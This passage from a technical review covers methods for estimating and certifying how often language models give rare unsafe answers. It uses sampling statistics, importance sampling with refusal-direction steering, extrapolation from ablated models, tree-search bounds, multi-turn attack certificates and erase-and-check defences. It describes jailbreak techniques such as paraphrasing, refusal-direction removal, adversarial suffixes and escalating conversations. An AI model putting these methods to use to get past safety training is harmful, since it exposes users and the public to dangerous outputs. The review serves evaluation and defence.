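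Another explanation for the exponential regime, proposed in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), is that the test set is finite. Any finite set has one request that is hardest to break. Once the others have almost certainly broken, the expected unbroken share depends on that request alone, and the share falls exponentially because each attempt has the same probability of breaking that request. In a set of 400 requests, this has to happen by the time the expected share is well below 1/400, or 0.25%. When Biroli recalculated his curves from random subsets of his requests, the change to exponential decline came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

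His experiments show that an exponential curve is weak evidence that every request carries some minimum risk, since a larger test set might contain harder requests. They don't refute Halder and colleagues' account of strong attacks, because he mainly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt and did not use their attack methods.

The judge can also create a false minimum risk. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers at random, no request can appear to have a risk below 1%, and the measured share of requests still unbroken after k attempts will fall at least as fast as 0.99ᵏ, even if some requests are perfectly safe. In Biroli's data, one judge flagged 4.4% of the answers from a small Qwen model as unsafe, while a stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the same answers. People who checked samples of the flags without knowing which judge had made them agreed with 14% of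 the first judge's and 79% of the second's. The hardest request would break after about 100 attempts with the first judge, but with the second it would take more than the 10,000 that Biroli tried.

Biroli also disputes the power law. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent measured over a short stretch of the curve starts low and levels off at a. In his data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. He proposes a model in which the logarithm of the risk approximately follows a bell curve. Fewer requests have a risk very close to zero in this model than under a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster.

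He fitted both models to results from up to 100 attempts and predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000. For two Qwen models, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and those of Feng and colleagues' Beta model by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. His model has five parameters and theirs has two, but his also predicted results for requests he left out of the fit. SABER's accuracy at ten times the tested number of attempts therefore does not guarantee its accuracy at a hundred times that number.

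### The time to the first unsafe answer

An evaluator can also ask how many answers a model will give until the first unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the time to unsafe sampling, T. If answers are independent and each has a probability p of being unsafe, T averages 1/p. For p = 0.0001, the average is 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the first unsafe answer comes within about 1,050 attempts. A cautious usage limit should therefore be based on a lower bound for T rather than its average.

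Davidov and colleagues construct a bound L(x) for each prompt x, such that T is at least L(x) for a chosen share of future prompts, such as 90%. The difficulty is that T is often unknown. If an evaluator stops after 500 safe answers, he knows only that T is greater than 500. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and the method borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such incomplete data. It has four steps:

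1. Train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, a low estimate of T.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and decide how many answers to sample for each, before seeing any of those answers.
3. Estimate how often an unsafe answer arrives earlier than predicted. Prompts that had a small chance of receiving enough samples count for more, to make up for similar prompts that received too few.
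4. Choose the highest level of prediction at which the estimated rate of early failures stays within 10%.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so the method either samples a prompt up to the predicted number of times or skips it, because stopping earlier would not test the prediction and continuing would waste samples. After calibration, the method computes the bound for a new prompt without sampling.

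The guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of calibration data, apart from a margin that shrinks as the number of calibration prompts grows. It holds even if the first model's predictions are poor, although the bounds may then be too low to be useful. It also holds when successive answers to the same prompt depend on one another, as they may when a user presses "regenerate" or an attacker revises the wording after each failure.

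Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings from a collection built to measure toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions, which an automated classifier labelled. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget, and larger budgets gave higher, more informative bounds. A simpler way of allocating samples missed the 90% target at small budgets.

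The 90% guarantee is an average over prompts. Ten percent of prompts may fail before their bounds, and these could be the most dangerous ones. An evaluator also can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and claim 90% reliability for that group. The guarantee requires that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts and that attempts unfold in the same way. It can cover an attacker who adapts if the calibration data came from attackers who adapt in the same way, but a new attack method could produce the first unsafe answer much earlier than the bound.

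## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

Forecasts from repeated attempts need some unsafe answers, but on many prompts the model refuses every time an evaluator samples it. Its risk could then be one in ten thousand or one in ten billion, and more sampling narrows this range only slowly. Faster methods exist, but they work well only when the evaluator can steer towards the unsafe answers.

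### What a clean test proves

In plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, the evaluator draws n answers to an input, counts the k unsafe ones and estimates the risk R as k/n. The estimate is right on average, but its typical error relative to the risk is

relative error = √((1 − R) / (n × R)) ≈ 1 / √(n × R)

An evaluator who draws n samples at a risk of R can expect n × R unsafe answers, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many appear. Ten unsafe answers give a relative error of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%. At a risk of one in 100,000, an evaluator needs about a million samples to see ten. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude for a reliable estimate.

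If all n answers are safe, the estimate is zero. That can't be exactly right for a model sampled at temperature 1, which gives every possible text some probability. An upper bound is more useful. Independent answers are all safe with probability (1 − R)ⁿ, and the largest R for which this probability is at least 5% is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean answers, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.0003. Claiming a risk below one in a million takes about three million clean answers.

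The 3/n rule is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works for any number of unsafe answers. If k of n answers are unsafe, the interval's one-sided 95% upper limit is the risk at which k or fewer unsafe answers would occur only 5% of the time.

| Unsafe answers seen | 95% upper bound | Samples needed to claim a risk below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
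| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

The evaluator has to fix n in advance. If he plans three million samples but continues to 4.7 million whenever he sees exactly one unsafe answer, hoping to see no more, a model with a risk of exactly one in a million will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the risk were at or above the bound, the test would find no unsafe outputs at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is safe, which would also depend on the evaluator's prior beliefs. The bound applies only to the input and decoder settings tested. If the evaluator draws a new prompt from D for each sample, the bound applies to the average risk over D. If the judge catches only half of all unsafe answers, the bound doubles to 6/n.

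Testing many requests also increases the chance that at least one bound is wrong. If an evaluator computes a separate 95% bound for each of 313 requests, up to about 16 of the bounds could be wrong on average. For all 313 to hold together with 95% confidence, a request with no unsafe outputs in n samples needs a bound of 8.7/n instead of 3/n. Even at three million samples per request, the test would require more than 900 million answers.

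### Importance sampling

An evaluator can save most of this work by sampling from a different model, called the proposal, that gives unsafe answers more often. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the proposal gives answer y, and P(y | x) the probability under the target, the model whose risk he wants to know. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample an answer y from the proposal.
2. Have the judge label it 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
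3. Multiply the label by the weight P(y | x) / q(y | x).
4. Repeat, and average the results.

The weight corrects for the exaggeration. If the proposal gives some answer a thousand times as often as the target does, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. To find the weight, the evaluator runs both models over the same text and multiplies their token probabilities together. The average is unbiased, because the expected result of one sample is

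Σ q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / q(y | x)] × label(y) = Σ P(y | x) × label(y) = R(x)

The proposal's probabilities cancel, so the choice of proposal doesn't affect the expected result, as long as the proposal can produce every unsafe answer that the target can.

In the earlier example, the model has four possible answers, two of which are unsafe, with probabilities of 0.00007 (A) and 0.00003 (B). If a proposal gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2, each sampled A has a weight of 0.00007/0.3, or about 0.00023, and each sampled B has a weight of 0.00003/0.2, or 0.00015. The expected value of the estimate is 0.3 × 0.00023 + 0.2 × 0.00015 = 0.0001, the true risk. With 100 samples, the relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need over 900,000 samples to reach the same relative error.

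The choice of proposal does affect the variance of the estimate. The ideal proposal gives only unsafe answers, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight then equals the risk R(x), so a single sample gives it exactly. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because scaling its probabilities to sum to 1 requires knowing R(x). Practical proposals approximate it, and their estimates vary more as the weights of the unsafe answers become more unequal.

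A poor proposal usually gives an estimate that is too low. Suppose the proposal gives A half the time but B only once in a million samples. The estimator is still unbiased, because B has a weight of 30 and the rare tests that include it give estimates high enough to offset the low ones. But 99.9% of tests with 1,000 samples will not include B. In those tests, the evaluator will report a risk of about 0.00007, with an apparent error of 3%, when the true value is 0.0001. The apparent error doesn't reflect the omission of B because it is calculated only from the answers that were sampled.

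Liu and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. They set up two proposal-based methods to find stories with a toxicity score above 5 from a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. At that threshold, both methods came within 8% of a reference value from plain sampling. Then they lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the samples. The reference risk rose to 0.000289, but the two methods gave 0.000113 and 0.000121, around 60% too low. An evaluator who widens the unsafe set should therefore build a new proposal.

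### Steering a model towards unsafe answers

Angell and colleagues construct the proposal by steering the target model, which means altering its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They average the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and use the difference as a candidate "refusal direction". Removing part of the activations' component along the chosen direction makes the model refuse less often.

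Strong steering produces more unsafe answers, but also wording that the target model is less likely to produce, so the weights become more uneven. To keep the proposal close to the target, the researchers can mix some of the target's token probabilities into the proposal's at every step. They can also switch back to the target after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, the two models' probabilities are identical and cancel, so only the opening of the answer affects the weight.

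Mixing ensures that the proposal can produce any answer the target can, but the weights can still be enormous. If the target contributes a tenth of the probability at each token, a 100-token answer could in principle have a weight as high as 10¹⁰⁰. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with a 10% chance of choosing the target, would cap the weight at 10.

The researchers try random combinations of settings on a tenth of the requests. They pick the combination that gives the highest probability to the unsafe answers they found, after weighting those answers by importance sampling. They use the same settings for every request to that model.

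They tested the method on the 313 undisguised requests mentioned earlier. For all five models, the table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples each.

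The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with these brute-force figures while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. The saving in computation is somewhat smaller, because the evaluator must also run the target over each sampled answer to find its weight.

The method also worked for undesirable answers to innocent questions. The researchers used 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 to test for invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size on both models they tested. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer behavior.

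The comparison is strongest for risks that 10,000 samples can measure. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.00048 to about 0.0018. (The paper prints the upper limit with the wrong exponent.) The researchers left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers, so agreement on the rest is weak evidence of the method's accuracy for risks far below one in 10,000, where evaluators need it most.

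### Paraphrases and unseen prompts

Because these estimates took less computation, it was practical for Angell and colleagues to measure the risk of all the paraphrases mentioned earlier, which the language model Grok-3 wrote. Rewording a request often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated risk was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst paraphrase, about 300 million times higher.

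The higher estimate is much more trustworthy than the lower one. At a risk of 5 in a trillion, an evaluator would need about 200 billion plain samples to expect one harmful answer. A proposal distribution that missed the most likely kind of harmful answer would also produce an estimate this small. For the same request, the method estimated Qwen2.5-7B's risk as exactly zero with the original wording and 0.14 with the worst paraphrase. The zero must mean that the samples contained no harmful answers.

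Plain sampling confirmed that the worst paraphrases are riskier than the original requests. For a subset of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker could therefore gain far more by rewording a request than by repeating it.

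The researchers next asked whether risks measured on some paraphrases predict the worst risk among others. They pooled all 7,725 paraphrases and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set. For each threshold t, they estimated F(t) as the share of evaluation prompts with a risk above t, then used 1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ to predict the probability that a batch of n new prompts would include at least one above t. The predictions closely matched the results on the remaining 70%.

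The test was easier than predicting the behaviour of a released model. Individual paraphrases were split at random, so nearly every request in the second set also appeared in the first with different wording. The method also predicts that no batch, however large, will exceed the highest risk in the evaluation set. Extrapolating beyond that risk requires a model of the distribution's tail, such as the one Jones and colleagues use in their forecasts.

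Angell and colleagues name several other limits. Steering requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply the method to a model they reach only through a company's interface. (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem for such models.) Importance sampling carries the judge's errors into the estimate, and a single false alarm with a large weight can distort it. The five models tested are small, and the tests cover only single questions without intermediate reasoning. Importance sampling would in principle work for long chains of reasoning, but each output's weight is a product over its tokens, so the weights will probably vary more as outputs get longer.

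### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't use weights. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, took Qwen 3 4B and a copy without its refusal direction. For each new token they blended the two models' scores:

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × copy's score

At α = 0 the blend is the unsafe copy, and at α = 1 it is the original model. The researchers measured how often the blend complied with a harmful request at values of α where compliance was common enough to observe. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line would give 0.001% for the original model.

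They tested whether the method could identify which HarmBench requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, using requests with which the original model had not complied in 100 attempts. It matched the accuracy of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts and did better than importance sampling. However, the importance-sampling baseline drew answers directly from the unsafe copy, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The accuracy measure also rewards ranking requests correctly, which a method can do even if all its probabilities are ten times too low.

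Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation about one pair of models. If the true curve bent beyond the last measured point, the prediction could be far off, and more samples at the measured points would not help. Importance sampling, by contrast, converges on the right answer as the samples increase. Extrapolation has the advantage of working for any test that a blended model can pass or fail, including whether an automated red team finds any harmful answer.

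### Redirecting samples midway

Importance sampling spends as much computation on answers that begin with a firm refusal as on promising ones. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend many partial answers at once, periodically dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues train "twist functions" that estimate how a partial answer is likely to turn out, and use them to decide which answers to copy. The approach was effective at drawing undesirable outputs from a model. Zhao and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds on the logarithm of the target distribution's total weight. When the target consists only of the unsafe answers, this total weight is the risk.

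Learning good twist functions takes extra computation. Liu and colleagues avoid it with weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physical simulation. The original model writes all the text, and each partial answer carries a weight. At regular checkpoints, the method sorts the partial answers into groups, then copies or drops answers so that each group has about the same number, without changing the group's total weight. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01 and two of them look suspicious. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and keeps 50 of the others, which share the remaining 0.98. The final estimate is the total weight of the unsafe answers.

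Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the texts, and that good grouping only reduces the variance. Early in an answer, they group texts by the model's internal activations, because a toxicity classifier can rarely judge a text from a few words. Later, they group by the classifier's score.

In their main test with the story-writing model, the reference risk was 0.0000124. The best version of their method gave 0.0000125, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 0.0000137, and the method of Angell and colleagues gave 0.0000167. These differences mean little because the reference came from about a million plain samples, of which only 13 were toxic stories. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.000007 to 0.000021, which includes all three estimates.

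The variation between repeated runs is better evidence. By this measure, the most efficient version of weighted ensemble sampling was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while the two proposal-based methods were about 0.5 and 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling on this prompt. The proposal-based methods returned a nonzero estimate in almost 90% of runs, whereas plain sampling with the same budget would have done so in about 16%. But a few runs with very large weights made their estimates unstable.

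Weighted ensemble sampling also performed better in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, but the harmful outputs were not very rare. For a disinformation request with a reference risk of 0.026, it estimated 0.022 from 1,024 samples, compared with 0.018 for the method of Angell and colleagues and 0.012 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Plain sampling would have found about 27 harmful answers with the same number of samples and estimated the risk reasonably well. The results show that the method works on a larger model, but not that it can measure a risk of one in a million on that model.

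Four of the same researchers released a related preprint in August 2026, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. As its title indicates, it combines twist functions with multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If a tenth of samples reach a first level of harmfulness, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on, the probability of reaching the ninth level is one in a billion, but the evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of a tenth.

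### Random inputs and the model's internals

Wu and Hilton estimate how often random inputs make a model output a particular token, rather than the risk from one fixed prompt. They draw the inputs from distributions such as English words or fragments of code.

The setting is artificial, but it allows a strict test of estimates against true probabilities. The models have only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could establish the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. All the target tokens were so rare that plain sampling with that many runs would almost always have estimated their probabilities as zero.

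Two of their methods use importance sampling on inputs. One raises the probability of each input token that tends to increase the target's score, treating every position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs with high scores, so it can also find combinations of tokens that affect the score only when they appear together. The first method did better on the smallest model, and the second did better on the larger ones.

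The other two methods don't search for inputs that cause the rare output. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target token.

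Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in one input in a thousand. If the parts are independent, the token appears once in a million inputs. In 65,536 runs, the evaluator would probably never see the token but would see each unusual part about 65 times, which is enough for a good estimate.

Both importance-sampling methods beat this approach, which beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider methods based on internals important because searching for bad inputs can be impractical. For example, a model might compute SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but treating the codes as random gives the probability of that code, about 10⁻⁷⁷. Red teams and importance sampling would both miss a dangerous behaviour whose trigger is equally hard to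 find. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the bad inputs that the search finds, while a method based on internals might reduce the risk from inputs that nobody has found.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up on the same models and distributions, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out a problem with the original scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice. They did this partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high.

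Parulekar and Liu propose a third approach, multilevel splitting on activations. They start with a population of artificial activations, drop those furthest from producing the target token, copy the rest, change the copies slightly, and repeat until the population produces the token. The estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but scattered more widely from token to token. Some were far too low, which they attribute to a poor match between real activations and the distribution they assumed.

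The better method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The second kind of scoring seems more appropriate for a safety test, because underestimating risk may let a dangerous model through, while overestimating it may create some unnecessary work for a developer.

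These experiments concern single tokens from very small models, and a developer who feared one particular token could block it. Wu and Hilton leave extending the methods to long outputs and more realistic inputs for future work. Parulekar and Liu also cite research from 2026 that estimates such probabilities without running the network on any samples, and that can outperform Monte Carlo sampling even for rare events. That research covers wide networks with random, untrained weights and simple input distributions, so its guarantees don't extend to trained language models.

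## Proven bounds and what they cover

An estimate based on samples can miss the most likely kind of unsafe answer and be far too low, with no sign of the error in the samples. A certificate is a proven bound on risk, so the chance that it is too low is either zero or known. But it holds only for the inputs it covers, and an attacker may be able to send others.

### Three kinds of guarantee

| What the certificate covers | What it proves | How an attacker falls outside it |
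|---|---|---|
| One input | R(x) lies above or below a number, with certainty | Changes the wording |
| A distribution D of inputs | An average or a share over D lies above or below a number, at a stated confidence | Chooses prompts instead of drawing them from D |
| Every input in a set | The defence holds for each prompt in the set | Sends a prompt that the set leaves out |

A certificate for one input no longer applies if an attacker changes a single word. A certificate for a distribution D bounds only the average risk over prompts drawn from D, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks the riskiest prompt in D and sends it every time. Only a certificate for a set of inputs still holds when an attacker chooses the prompt, provided the prompt is in that set. All three apply only to a particular model, decoder and judge.

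### A lower bound from part of the tree

Nazeri and colleagues prove bounds on the risk for one input by searching the tree of possible answers. Their unsafe set is closed under continuation, meaning that every continuation of an unsafe partial answer is also unsafe. Once the judge flags a partial answer, the whole probability of reaching it therefore counts as unsafe. The search doesn't continue beyond a flagged point, so no answer is counted twice and the probabilities of the flagged points can be added. Unsafe answers that the search hasn't found could only increase the total. If it has found two unsafe points with probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.000005, the risk is at least 0.000025.

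This reasoning holds however the search chooses its path, so a poor guide weakens the bound but can't make it false. The guide works as follows:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the target model's average activations on the two groups gives a "harmful" direction.
2. Score each partial answer by how closely its activations line up with that direction, multiplied by its probability. A small bonus for short texts keeps early branches in play.
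3. Extend the partial answer with the highest score by each of its K most likely next tokens.
4. Have the judge label the results, and add the probability of any unsafe ones to the bound.

Half of the computing budget goes to this search. The other half extends the most promising partial answers towards full length by always adding the most likely next token.

For a weapons-related request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1.0, the method gave a proven lower bound on risk of 4.25 in ten million after generating about 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no unsafe answers and gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0 to 0.052. That upper limit corresponds to about 70 short answers with none unsafe. If the risk were exactly 4.25 in ten million, an evaluator would need to sample more than two million answers on average to see an unsafe one.

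The result proves that the risk is above zero, but not that it is small. A true risk of 0.05, about 120,000 times the lower bound, would be consistent with both that bound and the sampling interval. Lower bounds can't rank models either. The highest bound for Phi-4 on a related request was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which could mean that Phi-4 is safer or that the search went badly. The search also produces unsafe answers that a developer can use in training.

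In this experiment, an output counted as unsafe if it contained any of three blacklisted chemical names. The proven figure is therefore the probability that one of those names appears, and the probability of usable instructions could be higher or lower.

### Bounding the risk from both sides

An upper bound requires adding up the safe answers too. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that sorts all the probability in the tree into three totals: safe, unsafe and unresolved. Since the three always sum to 1,

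unsafe total ≤ R(x) ≤ unsafe total + unresolved total

The program repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is complete, the program has the judge label it; otherwise, it extends the text by one token. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text per model run can bring the probability of every unfinished text below a chosen threshold in fewer runs.

In one worked example, a model answers a request to list files with computer commands, and the judge labels as unsafe any command that deletes files or changes permissions. After eight runs of the model, the outputs judged safe have a total probability of 0.58, those judged unsafe 0.09, and those still unresolved 0.33, so the risk lies between 0.09 and 0.42. If the judge can label unfinished commands, it flags the deletion command (0.12) and the permissions command (0.05) as soon as they appear, which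 raises the lower bound to 0.17 and saves three runs.

The researchers tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three kinds of failure: leaked e-mail addresses, insecure code and toxic text. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that its risk was above 10%, safe if BEAVER proved that its risk was below 10%, and undecided otherwise. For toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that sampled complete answers and added up their probabilities.

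Proving safety was harder, because a model can word a refusal in many ways, and each wording may be too improbable for BEAVER to resolve. In a separate test on toxic prompts, 301 of a Qwen reasoning model's chains of reasoning contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove for only one of them that the answer would be safe.

"Safe" here also means only that the risk is below 10%. To save memory, the program drops the least likely tokens and adds their probability to the upper bound. This added probability alone averaged about 2% per prompt for code and toxic text. A stricter search is possible but takes much more computation. In a test on insecure code, each tenfold reduction in the probability at which the search stops required five to six times as many runs and narrowed the gap between the bounds by a little over a third. At that rate, proving that the risk is below one in a million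 would take far too many runs for these prompts, even with answers of at most 32 tokens.

Wadhwa and colleagues also wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On 50 toxicity prompts to a Gemma model, their version proved that 20 were risky, and BEAVER proved that 47 were. The comparison favours BEAVER because it tests only whether the risk exceeds 10%. BEAVER stops once every unresolved text has a probability below 0.001, so it would probably miss the very unlikely branches that Nazeri and colleagues' search is designed to find.

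### From one prompt to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues define the distributional risk of D as the share of its prompts that BEAVER proves risky. Prompts that BEAVER leaves open count as not risky, so this share cannot exceed the true share of prompts with a risk above 0.1. To bound it, they draw 300 prompts at random, count those that BEAVER proves risky and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval. The verdict on each prompt is certain, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from generalizing from the 300 prompts to all of D.

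In the privacy test, a prompt lists five people with their e-mail addresses and asks for a sixth person's. The system instructions press the model to supply it. An answer fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the published e-mails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. BEAVER proved that 145 to 162 of the 300 prompts were risky, depending on the model. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that every model has a risk above 10% in at least 42% of the adversarial contexts.

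The five intervals overlap, so the test can't show which model leaks least. The true share of risky prompts could be above the upper end of any interval, because any open prompt might also be risky.

The contexts were also much alike, because they all came from a single pretext, in which the model is supposedly repairing a damaged database. A program varied it by inserting some of 20 extra instructions at random. The 42% figure therefore applies only to variations on this pretext, and a different one could give a much higher or lower share. The judge also counted any address on the list as a leak, whether or not it belonged to the person in question.

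### Distributions over conversations

An attacker can also approach a forbidden subject over several turns. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend statistical certificates to such conversations with a framework called C3LLM, which they presented at the 2026 ICLR conference. They certify one harmful goal at a time, from a list of 68 in chemistry and biology or cybercrime:

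1. Language models write questions that are related to the goal but less harmful, and the researchers keep 100 of them.
2. A program links pairs of questions that are moderately similar in meaning, which produces a graph.
3. A rule draws random conversations of five questions from the graph.
4. The evaluator runs 50 such conversations with the model under test, has GPT-4o judge the answers, and computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer.

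The researchers compare four rules for choosing questions. One picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak text before each with 20% probability. Two others follow links in the graph, and one of these must finish close to the harmful goal. The fourth moves towards the goal after the model answers and tends to retreat after it refuses.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risks, on cybercrime with random questions and jailbreak texts. Its median interval over the 40 cybercrime goals was 72% to 94%, which corresponds to 42 or 43 catastrophic conversations out of 50. At the other extreme, Amazon's Nova Premier had a median interval of 0 to 7.1% for the same goals under two of the rules. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the procedure cannot give an upper limit below 7.1%, so it can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe.

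### Does a distribution of attacks stand in for an attacker?

A lower bound on the probability of unsafe outputs also holds under adversarial inputs. An attacker can run the same procedure as the evaluator, so the best attacker must succeed at least as often as that procedure does. If 72% of random conversations lead to a catastrophic answer, a skilled attacker can expect at least that rate, provided the judge classifies the answers correctly.

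An upper bound on average risk doesn't bound the risk from an attacker who can keep trying and reuse what works. Suppose 2% of an attacker's conversations produce an unsafe output. In 50 independent attempts, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, which can then be repeated and shared. The earlier bound on an attacker's average risk is little help, because it doesn't limit the risk of any single prompt to the average. If D is uniform over 10,000 prompts, a proven average of one in 10,000 still allows one prompt to fail every time.

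The results also depend on which attacks the evaluator thought to include. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, Wang and colleagues obtained a median interval of 3% to 21% with random questions and jailbreak texts, but 20% to 47% with the adaptive rule. An evaluator who had tried only the random ones would have thought the model considerably safer.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a second language model could choose the attacker's next move from the conversation so far, as long as the whole process still defines a distribution. This would make the simulated attack more realistic, but the certificate would cover only that attacking model with its instructions and budget. A developer would have to repeat the test whenever a better attacking model appeared.

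### Guarantees for every prompt in a set

An attacker can choose any prompt, so a defence must work for every prompt in a stated set. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents such a defence for attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. The procedure, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens from the prompt in every way the assumed attack could have added them. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The added tokens therefore can't hide a request that the filter would flag without them.

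The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives approximate counts for a prompt of 100 tokens when d is 20.

| Allowed change | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 2,000 |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | 7 × 10²⁰ |

More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one innocent text in a thousand, independently each time, 21 checks would block 2% of innocent prompts and 2,000 checks would block 86%.

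With Llama 2 as the filter and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure certifiably detected 92% of harmful prompts from AdvBench and labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. The 92% is the filter's accuracy on the original requests, so Kumar and colleagues could compute it without running any attacks. The guarantee covers every suffix up to that length, but the 92% is an average over requests. An attacker can get around the guarantee without adding a suffix, by making one of the 8% of requests that the filter misses or by rewording a request until the filter no longer detects it.

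Smoothing, the other main approach, comes from image classification. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's predictions. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the usual Gaussian noise doesn't apply to text, which is made of separate tokens. Defences for language models instead hide or replace parts of the prompt at random.

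Hiding tokens gives the simplest proof. Suppose a detector examines many copies of a prompt, and the defence hides each token in each copy with probability β. If an attacker has replaced d tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability βᵈ. Such a copy looks exactly as it would have without the attack, so the attack can lower the share of copies that the detector flags by at most

1 − βᵈ

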